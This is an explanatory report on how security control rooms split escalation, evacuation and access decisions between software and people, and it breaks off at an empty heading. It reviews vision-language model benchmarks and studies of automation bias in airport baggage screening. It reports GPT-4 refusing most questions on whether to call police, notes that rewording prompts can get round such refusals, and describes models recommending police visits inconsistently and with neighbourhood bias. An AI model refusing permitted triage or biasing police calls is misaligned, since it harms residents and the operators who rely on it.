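# Dividing Escalation, Evacuation and Access Decisions Between Automated Systems and People in Security Operations

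## Which security decisions are in dispute, and how are they divided today?

In a control room, security staff receive alarms and video from a site and decide how to respond. A hospital or museum may run its own, while a house or small shop usually pays a commercial monitoring centre, which may be in another city and serve many customers. The equipment used to be simple. When a door contact opened, a light came on and somebody looked into it. Manufacturers have since added machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It can find a person in a video picture, sort alarms by apparent urgency, or compare a face at a gate with stored photographs. Some newer products also carry out the response.

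Most disputes about these products concern three kinds of decision. Escalation means either passing an event to someone with more power to act, such as a supervisor or the police, or starting a lockdown, which secures the doors against an attacker. Evacuation means ordering people out of a building or part of one. Access decisions grant, refuse or withdraw entry to a place or a computer system.

Operators often have only minutes and little information, and their mistakes affect other people. If an operator mistakes a cleaner for an intruder, the call can bring armed officers to confront the cleaner. An evacuation can send a crowd down the stairs, which is dangerous if the threat is downstairs. A lockdown confines people who may need to get out, and a refused badge can keep a nurse out of her own ward. Many of these actions are also hard to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026),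 a paper on AI systems in regulated work, treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. The same is true in a control room, where a supervisor's approval does not make a patrol car easier to recall.

### One alarm, from the sensor to the police

One example is a burglar alarm in a closed shop at two in the morning. The procedure below comes from a marked-up revision draft of the *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024) by The Monitoring Association, the trade body for American monitoring companies.

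When a sensor trips in an armed system, control units that meet a related American standard run a timer before sending a signal out of the building. If someone disarms the system in that time, the signal is never sent. The person at the keypad therefore makes the first decision, which is whether the signal goes out.

Otherwise the signal reaches the monitoring centre, where it starts at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. At Level 0, the centre does not call the emergency services. At Level 1, it calls them with no further information. Level 2 adds proof, or a high probability, that somebody is on the premises. Level 3 adds an apparent threat to property, and Level 4 an apparent threat to life. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024), a one-page summary of the published version, has the same five levels. The operator uses whatever cameras and microphones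 the site has to look and listen for signs of a person, and moves the level up or down.

At Levels 1 and 2, the operator then tries to reach the customer's contacts, more than once if necessary, to find out whether the alarm is genuine. At Level 3, the operator may skip those calls if the local jurisdiction and the site's instructions allow it. At Level 4, the operator goes straight to the emergency communications centre, which takes emergency calls and sends the police. A customer's standing instructions alone cannot raise the level, but public safety authorities may change the process.

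Staff at the emergency centre decide whether to send officers and how urgently, based partly on the alarm level. The officers decide what to do when they arrive. If the monitoring centre later learns that there is no emergency, it must contact the agency and try to cancel the response, but a patrol may already have arrived.

The draft standard from The Monitoring Association also allows software to act at several points where a reader might expect an operator. Video analytics can raise an alarm to Level 2 without any operator seeing the video. They can also supply the confirmation of a threat to life required for Level 4, the top of the scale, for instance by detecting a weapon that someone is presenting in a threatening way. Analytic confirmation that no threat is present is enough for Level 0, the bottom of the scale, which ends the matter with no call to anyone. The draft permits these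 uses, but it is poor evidence of how many centres have adopted them.

The draft includes a loose check on all this. At least every 90 days, a centre must review a random sample of its alarms. If fewer than 80% of the levels in the sample were accurate, it must retrain staff, adjust the software or otherwise fix the cause.

Automation is less common at the final stage, the police response. In *Smart dispatching*, a futures study for a Californian police training programme, police lieutenant Tyler Jamison reports that San Jose, Portland and Austin have deployed AI agents to help with non-emergency calls. He answers "not quite" to the question of letting software dispatch officers to major incidents, although he thinks it is only a matter of time.

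### Four ways to divide a decision

Engineers worked on this problem for aircraft and power stations long before it arose in shopping centre control rooms. The usual reference is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and points out that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Its scale for choosing an action has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Four arrangements, simplified from that scale, cover most practice in physical security.

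| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | Software reports what it has detected; a person chooses and carries out any response | Nothing happens |
| Approval before action | Software proposes a specific action and waits for a person to agree | Nothing happens |
| Action after a veto window | Software announces an action and carries it out after a fixed time unless a person stops it | The action goes ahead |
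| The machine acts alone | Software acts at once, and people find out during or afterwards | The action has already happened |

The right-hand column gives the default action, which usually gets too little attention. At two in the morning, a lone operator may be on the telephone or in the toilet. A system that needs approval then does nothing, which is bad if the threat is real, while a system with a veto window acts on its own after a delay.

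All four arrangements already exist in some form. The mildest is a home camera that only informs. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes a Houston woman whose camera reported a fire at her neighbour's house. She played the video and saw brake lights. *What still requires human judgement in the age of AI-driven security systems*, an article in a security trade publication, gives an example of approval before action, in which analytics trigger a door lockdown but may need a supervisor's consent when the building is occupied in certain ways. The timer on the burglar alarm is a very old form of veto window, although the person at the keypad holds the veto, not the control room.

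Verkada, which sells cameras and software, offers an example of a system that acts alone. Company representatives described it to the journalist Sage Lazzaro for *Risk vs. Reward*, an article in the magazine of ASIS International, the professional association for security managers. The system spots an intruder and plays a recorded warning through a loudspeaker. If the person stays, it composes a second warning that mentions their clothes or bag, and could then set off alarms to bring a security response or notify the police. This is the company's own account, without test results.

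Lazzaro's article also identifies compounding error as the main weakness of such a sequence. Suppose the software mistakes a night worker wearing headphones for an intruder. The worker does not hear the warning and so resembles an intruder who refuses to leave. The second decision then looks better founded than the first, even though it rests on the same mistake.

Requiring approval for everything would prevent that, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every step once AI agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval as a system proves reliable. Under that scheme, a loudspeaker warning and a police call from the same Verkada camera could be handled differently, though someone would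 still have to decide which actions need more human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. It lists two open problems at the level where the user only approves: how to stop approvals from becoming meaningless, and how to recognise a consequential action that nobody specified in advance. Brian Allen, a lawyer and former security practitioner whom Lazzaro interviewed, makes a similar complaint about the phrase "a human in the loop", and wants companies to state where the person comes in, why there, and on what criteria.

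### Why most alerts can be false

A false alarm is an alert when there is no threat. A miss is a real threat that produces no alert, or that a person or automated system dismisses. The trade-off between the two depends heavily on the base rate, or how often the threat occurs among everything the system examines. People are bad at judging this effect intuitively.

Here is an invented example. A system examines 1,000,000 video clips, of which 10 show a real threat. It detects 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless clips. The true alerts come to 0.99 × 10, or about 10. The false ones come to 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

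9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. A salesman could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate, since it classifies that share of all clips correctly. A system that never raised an alert at all would score 99.999%.

Better detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real, which would still be about 1% if the system caught all 10 threats. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but for half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to roughly one clip in 100,000. A higher base rate also helps. With 1,000 threats among the million clips, about half the alerts would be real with the same software. This is one reason the burglar alarm has its chain of checks. A figure moving inside a locked and armed shop is far more likely to be an intruder than a figure in an open lobby, and each failed attempt to reach a keyholder who could explain the movement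 makes an intruder slightly more likely.

False alarms in practice are also less evenly spread than the invented ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works out mathematically how screening for rare events produces false alerts. Its calculation assumes that unusual signs occur independently, so the result is a lower bound on the number of false alerts. A mass gathering or a natural disaster makes many signs appear together, which raises the number. The paper does not test this against operational data, which the owners of surveillance systems mostly keep private. Still, it is plausible that false alerts increase during a disaster, when operators also have the least time to spare.

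The low base rate causes a different problem under each arrangement. If the software in the example called the police by itself, it would make about 1,000 needless calls for 10 useful ones. Under approval before action, a person would have to reject about 1,000 proposals and still recognise the 10 useful ones, and someone who rejected every proposal would be right 99% of the time. Relaxing approval as a system proves itself is also hard to justify, because a building may go years without an armed intruder, and a clean record over those years is little evidence of how the software would respond to one.

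Missed threats also cause harm, and people miss them too. When thieves took crown jewels worth more than $100 million from the Louvre, the museum's cameras recorded them. According to the official inquiry, as Lazzaro recounts it, the control room had too few screens to show every live feed at once, and guards took up to 8 minutes to switch to the right one. The police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had gone. Vendors have cited the theft as an argument for AI, and it is a decent one, but even the mildest of the four arrangements could have supplied the earlier alert that the control room lacked.

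### Two positions, and who holds them

In *Responsible AI in Security*, Florian Matusek argues that people should decide whether to escalate to the police, whether to evacuate, and whether to grant access during an emergency. He thinks software should help operators find information, for example by searching hours of footage for a described object. Matusek directs AI strategy at Genetec, which sells security software, and wrote the piece as a guest post for the Security Industry Association, a trade body that published it with a disclaimer.

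He gives two independent reasons. The first is that machine learning recognises patterns well but handles ambiguous, high-stakes situations badly. He offers no measurements for this claim about performance, and a better model could make it false. The second is that people bear the responsibility, which would still be true even if the software made fewer mistakes than the operator.

Six executives from other security companies make much the same argument in *What still requires human judgement in the age of AI-driven security systems*. Kurt Takahashi, who runs the monitoring company Netwatch, says that AI does not grasp intent. The article gives the example of someone loitering at a perimeter, who may be a delivery driver waiting for clearance, a maintenance worker or a threat. The example is fair but shows less than it seems to, because an operator looking at the same picture may not know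 either, and finds out by checking the delivery schedule or ringing the gate. Software with access to the schedule could do some of that checking.

Jordan Hill, co-founder of HiveWatch, which sells a platform for security teams, takes the opposing view in ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration*. He describes systems that take "first-pass decisions" without a person, handling the 90% of situations that follow established patterns and passing the exceptions to operators. He bases his case on staff exhaustion, saying that staff face thousands of alerts a day and citing Security Industry Association research that operators miss 45% of screen activity after 20 minutes of continuous watching. He also reports that organisations have cut the time they take to resolve alarms by more than 90%. The article gives no data to support either 90% figure and does not name the organisations.

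Hill and Matusek are closer on the gravest decisions than their tone suggests, since Hill also wants people to remain accountable when incidents escalate. They differ over events that never reach a person. When software closes an alarm as routine, it has decided not to escalate, and if the alarm was real, nobody in the control room saw the miss. Hill treats this automatic closing as the main benefit of automation, while Matusek does not discuss it.

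Nearly everyone quoted here, on either side, has something to sell, but that does not always lead them to argue for more automation. A vendor who insists that the customer's staff make the final decision also puts the blame for a bad decision on them, and the article with the six executives warns integrators, the firms that install these systems, that overstating AI autonomy can create liability. None of these pieces is an independent survey of how control rooms divide decisions in practice.

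Both positions include claims that evidence could disprove. Matusek's claim about performance would be wrong if software judged ambiguous events as well as trained operators do under the same time pressure. Hill's would be wrong if the alarms his systems close as routine included real threats. People would have to review a sample of the closed alarms to find out.

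## What can machine learning judge reliably from video and sound?

Researchers have tested parts of Matusek's claim that machine learning recognises patterns well but handles ambiguous, high-stakes situations badly. Their results make more sense when four tasks are considered separately, because the same system can do one well and another badly.

Suppose a camera at a railway depot shows a man climbing the fence at night. Recognition means noticing that somebody is climbing the fence. Foresight means predicting that he is about to step onto a live rail. Reading intent means working out whether he came to steal cable or fetch a lost drone. Judging the response means choosing between the loudspeaker, a guard and the police. In the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, the first three tasks are part of analysing information, and the fourth is part of choosing an action.

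Most of the recent tests use vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images or video. Older detectors could only report items on a fixed list, while a vision-language model will answer a question about any of the four tasks. Its bad answers are as fluent as its good ones.

### Recognising an event

The most encouraging results come from *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* by Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) of the University of Mons. They asked several systems whether a security operator needed to look at a clip because it showed violence or danger. The 799 clips came from XD-Violence, a public collection of videos with soundtracks, which labels 499 of them violent. The violent label covers fighting, shootings, riots, abuse, car accidents and explosions.

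The two best designs performed almost the same. One was a single model that took in the pictures and sound directly, and it had an F1 score of 0.968. The other, which scored 0.967, used separate programs to describe the video every four seconds, detect objects, tag sounds and transcribe speech. A language model then read all their outputs in chronological order and answered yes or no.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real events that produce an alert. The formula is

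F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which gives 1 for a perfect system and a low score if either measure is low. On these clips, 0.967 works out at about 33 wrong answers out of 799. That is very good, although a system that answered yes to everything would still score 0.77, because 62% of the clips are violent.

Violence appeared in 62% of the test clips, a higher share than any control room sees. If half of the 33 errors were false alarms, the system flagged between 5% and 6% of the harmless clips. In the earlier example of a million clips with 10 real threats, that rate would produce more than 50,000 false alerts. The true number might be far lower, because much real footage shows an empty corridor, which is easier to classify than a film scene. It cannot be worked out from an F1 score on a mostly violent test set.

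The clips also differ from CCTV footage. Most come from films, news and web videos, where somebody has usually pointed the camera at the action. Most are also clear-cut. Two people, one of them an author of the study, checked 120 clips without time pressure and agreed with nearly all the labels.

The few hard cases are more informative. Both annotators were unsure about a clip of threatening stares, and they disagreed about a clip of motorcyclists closing in on a car to attack the people inside. Only one annotator saw a clip of men trying to pull a girl down from a tree, and that annotator thought an operator should look at it. All three clips are labelled normal, so a system that dismissed the clips of the car and the girl was marked correct on both. Mokhtari and colleagues make no claim about how their systems would perform on real monitored footage.

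Adding sound tags to the notes raised F1 by only 0.012, even though the annotators relied on sound or speech for 86% and 94% of the clips that they thought an operator should see. Most of the right answers could already be reached from the pictures, which left little room to improve. The off-the-shelf sound tagger also missed much of what the annotators heard. In segments where an annotator had relied on sound, the tagger, at its stricter setting, detected a violent sound in 76% of shootings but only 25% of fights and 11% of abuse. The tagger's categories cover blows and cries poorly. A microphone system that works for gunshots may therefore miss an assault.

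The researchers also found a fault in the written descriptions. In an early prompt, they instructed the model that described the video to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible. The model then ended 91% of its descriptions with a sentence saying that none were visible, sometimes right after describing a gun. The researchers reworded the prompt before they ran the reported tests, and after that only 6% of descriptions contained any negative statement.

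This was easy to fix once somebody had read the output. But a control room that buys its software may never see the prompt. Under The Monitoring Association's draft standard, the same sentence could close an alarm.

The object detector also made the opposite mistake, identifying phones, cameras and tools as guns. These errors did the most harm in a variant where the language model searched the notes piecemeal. The researchers examined 13 false alarms that occurred in this variant but not when the model received all the notes together, and found that false detections had caused 8 of them. In the full notes, each supposed pistol appeared next to a description that made it implausible. Narrower products, such as gun detectors in schools and face recognition at gates, have their own test records, as does alert triage in cyber security.

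Results on real CCTV are much worse, though the models were also weaker. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four small vision-language models on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance videos. The researchers showed each model one still frame per second and asked, for example, whether it showed an act of fighting. They also checked all 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by eye and marked whether the crime was visible. Two of the researchers work for CY4GATE, a company in Rome. The F1 scores below were calculated from the paper's rates.

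| Model | Flagged, among frames showing the crime | Flagged, among other frames | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 0.60 |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 0.59 |

Flagging every frame would give an F1 of 0.57. InstructBLIP nearly does this, and its F1 is far higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL, which Cavasin and colleagues rank as the most useful of the four models because it is selective. A buyer who compared products on F1 alone could easily pick the wrong one.

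The paper's headline figure also needs care. The most reliable model, Qwen2.5-VL, flagged potentially relevant activity in more than 66% of the videos, but this counts any crime video in which it flagged at least one frame. InstructBLIP reached 99% on the same measure by flagging nearly everything, and Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 23% of the shooting videos. However, Qwen2.5-VL raised an alert in under 2% of runs on ordinary footage, in which the researchers queried 50 normal videos for each of 13 crimes in three wordings.

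These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and a single frame does not show movement, which often distinguishes a hug from a grapple. VESSI therefore probably understates what a current model could do with CCTV, and the Mons study probably overstates it.

Models also err in different directions. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* that models lean towards calling surveillance footage normal, so they often miss crimes, and that step-by-step reasoning strengthens this tendency. When they added a final step that looks specifically for anomalies, F1 on difficult low-resolution footage rose by 11.8 percentage points. InstructBLIP, by contrast, leaned towards calling footage abnormal. A control room would have to find out which way its software leans, and check again whenever the supplier changes the model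 or the prompt.

### Foreseeing harm

Recognising a fall after it has happened is too late to prevent it. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could warn of accidents in time, using 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. The accidents happen on roads, at home, in industry and in healthcare. The researchers used a video generator to make the industry and healthcare videos because they found no suitable real collections.

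The test imitates a live feed. A model sees up to three seconds of video at a time, in a window that moves forward 0.3 seconds per step until the accident or the end of the clip. The model never sees later frames, and it keeps only its own short summary of earlier ones. At each step it must decide whether to warn now, and about what.

Annotators marked when the danger first became visible and when the accident began. On the strictest measure, the model succeeds on a video only if its first warning comes after the danger becomes visible and at least one second before the accident, and identifies the right danger.

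Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 20.0%. It gave at least one warning before 93.6% of the accidents, but only 30.8% of its first warnings were correctly timed, and about a third of those named the wrong danger. It also gave a false warning in most of the safe videos. Zhao and colleagues report false-warning rates by type of video for 11 of the 13 models. Weighting those rates by the number of clips gives the overall figures below.

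| Model | Risk videos with a correct first warning | Safe videos with a false warning | Safe surveillance videos with a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 83% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 47% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12% | 53% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12% | 37% | 24% |
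| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 55% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 12% | 8% |

Even at 8%, the lowest figure in the last column, a single camera would produce nearly 90 false alarms a day, because those surveillance clips last 83 seconds on average. Most sites are quieter than the clips for most of the day, but most control rooms have many cameras.

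The strict score and the false alarm rate had a correlation of 0.64 across the 13 models, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn, and hardly at all in how well they understand danger. The table only partly supports this. This correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and Gemini 3 Flash matches Claude Opus 4.7 on the strict score with a little over half as many false alarms.

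The timing of the first warnings is better evidence for their view. The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but most of the extra warnings came before there was anything to warn about. No model's first warning was well timed in more than 31% of the risk videos.

The models' explanations were often wrong even when the timing of their warnings was right. Usually the explanation identified the wrong object, or the wrong kind of object, such as a pedestrian when the danger was a car. In one video, severe hail and wind were damaging a back yard, but the warning was about flames near an outdoor grill.

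Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models react to how much is going on in a scene. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes a related fault on building sites, where models raise false alarms because they rely on which things usually appear together and ignore where those things are in the picture. It also points out that researchers have not established how vision and language work together in these models, which makes it hard to tell errors in seeing from errors in reasoning.

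Accuracy varied widely by setting. In home and surveillance video, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56% of the risk videos and gave false warnings in 23% of the safe ones. In road video, it timed the first warning correctly in only 6% and gave false warnings in 82%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home tends to look unusual, like open flames or a stranger at 2:30 a.m., while the seconds before a crash look like ordinary traffic. If they are right, software should do better in a locked warehouse at night than in a busy station, where people often run and shout for harmless reasons.

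The median gap between a well-timed first warning and the accident was only 1.7 seconds. Nobody can read and approve a proposal that quickly, so a system that needs approval before acting will act too late when danger develops this fast. The fast road accidents lower the median. In the home-camera videos, the danger was typically visible for about 12 seconds before the accident, which is long enough for a loudspeaker warning but still very short for a human decision.

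The models were also too slow and expensive for continuous use when the researchers measured them in May 2026. The fastest typically took 3.5 seconds to answer, but a new question was due every 0.3 seconds, and running Claude Opus 4.7 on one camera would have cost about $12,000 a day. These problems look easier to fix than the false alarms, because computing tends to get cheaper and a control room could query the model only when something moves.

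The main limitation for security work is that the test covers accidents and largely leaves out crime. It excludes hazards from deliberate stunts or staged crashes, and dangers that a viewer could detect only by sound. The researchers report no human score on the same test, so it is unclear how far 20% falls below what a human guard would achieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that screened the candidate videos for predictable accidents, which may have tilted the set slightly in its favour. But it ran with its reasoning set to a minimum, and might have done better with more.

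### Reading intent

Security staff usually have to judge intent to foresee an incident, because a burglary, unlike a fall, is deliberate. None of the studies above directly tests whether machine learning can judge intent, and Mokhtari and colleagues state that their systems do not infer it.

Tests on crime footage come closer to measuring whether a model can judge intent, because many of the categories are defined partly by purpose. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) prompts a model to sort clips into 14 kinds of event, with burglary defined as unauthorised intrusion to commit theft. A camera can show a man climbing through a window, but not whether he has permission or what he means to do inside. A model could still pick the right category quite often by learning what burglaries usually look like, but it would then be wrong about a tenant who climbs in because he has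 lost his keys. A proper test would need to establish what each person was doing, from an arrest record or the tenant's own account, and include many innocent people who look guilty.

Speech is probably the most direct evidence of intent a sensor can pick up, since people sometimes announce what they are about to do. Mokhtari and colleagues had a language model mark threats in transcribed dialogue. Their first definition of a threat included giving orders, and the model marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands. When they restricted the definition to threats of violence, it marked 129. Adding speech to the notes then made no clear difference to accuracy. This is only weak evidence that speech doesn't help, because most of the violence in those clips was visible. Speech would matter most before any violence starts, a period the study did not examine separately.

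Tests on written stories give some idea of how well models can work out what people believe, intend and feel, an ability called theory of mind. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews this research. GPT-3 largely failed such tests. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard puzzles, but small changes to a puzzle can still make them fail, and they do markedly worse than people at following a developing conversation.

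These models are already old, and their results on text puzzles don't show how a current model would interpret silent footage. Footage may well be harder, because a story about false beliefs usually specifies who saw what, and video from a camera over a loading bay doesn't.

People have trouble with such footage too. Two annotators with no time limit both gave up on the clip of threatening stares. None of these studies let a model look things up or question the person on camera, as an operator can, so they don't show whether software that could do these things would read intent as well as an operator.

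### Judging what response is warranted

A system could recognise every event correctly and still be bad at choosing how to respond. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet to make that choice. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results should not be used to describe current products.

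The researchers used 928 videos that owners of Ring doorbell cameras had shared on Amazon's Neighbors app in 2019. Each showed one person near a home in or around Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York. Paid annotators sorted the videos by activity, and 39% fell into categories the researchers counted as crimes (theft and actual or attempted break-ins).

Each model received up to ten still frames and a sentence explaining that an unfamiliar person was near someone's home. The researchers then asked either whether a crime was happening or whether the police should be called. They asked each question three times per video, which gave 2,784 answers per model.

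| Model | Said yes, a crime is happening | Said yes, call the police | Ambiguous or refused on the police question | Recommended the police, among videos with no annotated crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 109 | 2,246 | 11.9% (refusals left out) |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0 | 1,284 | 369 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 337 | 1,237 | 1,230 | 43.0% |

None of Gemini 1.0's answers identified a crime in progress, but 46% of them recommended calling the police. GPT-4 refused to answer about four-fifths of the questions on whether to call the police. In a working alarm system, a refusal would have the same effect as a miss. Jain and colleagues note that a developer could get round refusals by rewording the prompt or asking again.

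It is not strictly contradictory for a model to answer that a video shows no crime and still recommend calling the police. A neighbour might sensibly report a man who is trying car doors without being sure that he has committed a crime. But this would justify the models' recommendations only if they picked out the suspicious videos. GPT-4 and Gemini did so to some extent, recommending the police noticeably more often when the annotators had seen a crime. Claude barely did. In neighbourhoods where white residents were not the majority, it recommended calling the police for 45.4% of the videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without.

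The time of day and the neighbourhood also influenced the answers more than they should have. All three models recommended calling the police more often at night. The prompts did not mention the neighbourhood, but GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in whiter areas once the researchers had controlled for the activity, the time of day and several other factors. Among videos with a crime, however, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white areas (65% of videos) than elsewhere (52%).

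None of the three models was more likely to recommend calling the police on people with darker skin. Jain and colleagues had not expected this, and suspect that the field's long attention to skin-tone bias had fixed that problem but left a less obvious one. A buyer who tested only for skin-tone bias would have passed all three models.

The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Claude gave different kinds of answer for 77% of the videos the researchers could compare, and Gemini and Claude did so for 65%. If a camera company had used one of these models, a household's chance of a police visit would have depended heavily on which one the company chose.

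It is unclear how bad this is, because nobody established the right answers. The researchers had annotators describe the activity but did not ask them whether to call the police. The crime labels also contain some guesswork about intent, since trying to open the house door counted as an attempted break-in, and a guest at the wrong address might do the same. Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call the police as often as Gemini and Claude recommended, but they left comparing the models with people to future work.

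No one appears to have repeated the test with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may well answer more consistently, but there is some reason for doubt. Song and colleagues report in their survey that language models give contradictory moral judgements when someone rewords or translates the question.

The right response depends largely on information that isn't in the video, such as whether the building is occupied, how far away the police are, and how much harm a mistaken visit would do to the person on the doorstep. The Ring models had none of this information, and better vision would not supply it. A useful repeat of the test would include it, and would also show the same videos to experienced operators with the same few minutes to decide.

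## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The models in these tests made many errors. The obvious safeguard is to have a person check each output before it takes effect, but this only helps if the person approves the right proposals and rejects the wrong ones. Reviewers can accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), or stop believing a machine that has raised too many false alarms (the cry-wolf effect).

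Some of the best evidence comes from airport baggage screening, where researchers can put a known bomb in an X-ray image and check whether the screener and the machine were right. They can also test working screeners instead of students. The machine in these studies is an explosives detector that draws a red frame round any part of the image that might contain explosive.

When a red frame appears, a screener in some countries examines the image and may clear the alarm. In most countries, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, a flagged bag goes automatically to a second officer, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive.

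### Dismissing alarms that are real

In the newsletter, the psychologist David Huegli summarises an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2020. Professional screeners searched simulated baggage for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, and could clear the detector's alarms. Trained screeners are good at spotting a complete bomb, which has a battery, a detonator and wires, but a bare explosive often looks like harmless organic material. The researchers compared three detector settings.

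| Detector setting | Explosives flagged | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Tuned for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the typical machine, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so the two together found fewer of these explosives than the machine flagged alone.

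The last two columns nearly match, which means screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A perfect reviewer would also produce this match, by acting on every true alarm and no false ones, but these screeners were far from perfect. They did better than chance, since they acted on true alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones.

The problem may well be worse at a real checkpoint. Airports use software that inserts pictures of prohibited items into the X-ray images of real bags, and they send staff through with dummy weapons. CASRA estimates that even with these tests, only 1% to 2% of images contain an explosive, real or simulated. At 2%, the share of the typical machine's alarms that are real would be

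(0.02 × 0.86) ÷ (0.02 × 0.86 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.08,

or 8%. At 1% it would be about 4%. If screeners go on matching their responses to the share of real alarms, they would act on very few. The experiment did not test rates that low, so this is an extrapolation.

### Missing what the machine missed

The 2020 experiment mainly shows the cry-wolf effect. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) also measured what happens when the detector raises no alarm. It tested 98 screeners from an international airport on bombs built into laptops and other electrical goods, with up to 15 seconds per image. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms on 336 harmless images.

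One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays and missed 60% of the bombs the detector hadn't flagged. Another group saw them inside packed bags, where they are harder to inspect, and missed 82%. The researchers attribute these misses to over-reliance on the detector.

That is probably only part of the explanation. A third group saw the trays without a detector and found significantly fewer bombs than the aided group, which found about 54%. The unaided screeners therefore missed more than 46%. Some of the 60% must be due to how hard these bombs are to see, and the four unflagged ones may have been harder than the rest. No unaided group saw the packed bags, so there is no way to tell how much of the 82% is due to difficulty and how much to automation bias.

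The same screeners also dismissed 42% of the true alarms on trays and 54% of those on bags. They trusted the detector too little when it raised an alarm and too much when it didn't, so it is hard to fix the problem by telling staff either to trust it more or to trust it less. Both errors were more common with packed bags. A screener who cannot make out a bomb has little evidence to weigh against the knowledge that most alarms are false and most images without an alarm are harmless.

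When screeners can see the threat for themselves, they do much better. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 99 screeners working with a detector that again flagged 75% of bombs. These bombs were not built into electronics, and the screeners found between 90% and 93% of them. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they must have caught at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed.

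The experiments differed in more than visibility. Real threats were more common in the 2025 experiment, and 60% of its alarms were correct, compared with 26% in 2022. Either difference could have made the screeners more willing to act.

The 2025 experiment tested a subtler error, in which the detector draws a frame around a harmless object in a bag that has a knife or gun elsewhere. Screeners who saw many of these misplaced alarms found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. Guns, which are easier to spot, were less affected. Screeners may have missed weapons because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. A box around one person on a control room screen might also distract an operator from someone else in the picture, although the experiment did not test that.

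### Long shifts and rare threats

People also lose attention when they watch for a long time and little happens. European rules require airport screeners to take at least a 10-minute break after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. Hill's 45% figure for control rooms suggests the same problem, but no measurement method is given.

The airport experiments provide little evidence of how attention fades over a shift. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes in a quiet room, with a break halfway through to comply with the European rule. In 2025, the screeners took the test before their shift began. Participants were therefore fairly fresh, and a lone operator at four in the morning may do worse.

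Prohibited items were also unusually common, appearing in 12.5% of the images in 2022 and 24% in 2025, compared with 2% to 4% at airports that use inserted pictures and dummy weapons. Huegli and colleagues chose the higher rate to get enough data and acknowledge that people may detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer. Threats can be far rarer in a control room than at those airports.

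The inserted pictures make threats less rare for airport screeners and let managers see how often each screener misses one. Most control rooms have no equivalent, but they could mix staged recordings into their alarm queues for the same purpose, provided that nobody could pass a staged alarm on to the police by mistake.

### When the alarm triggers the search

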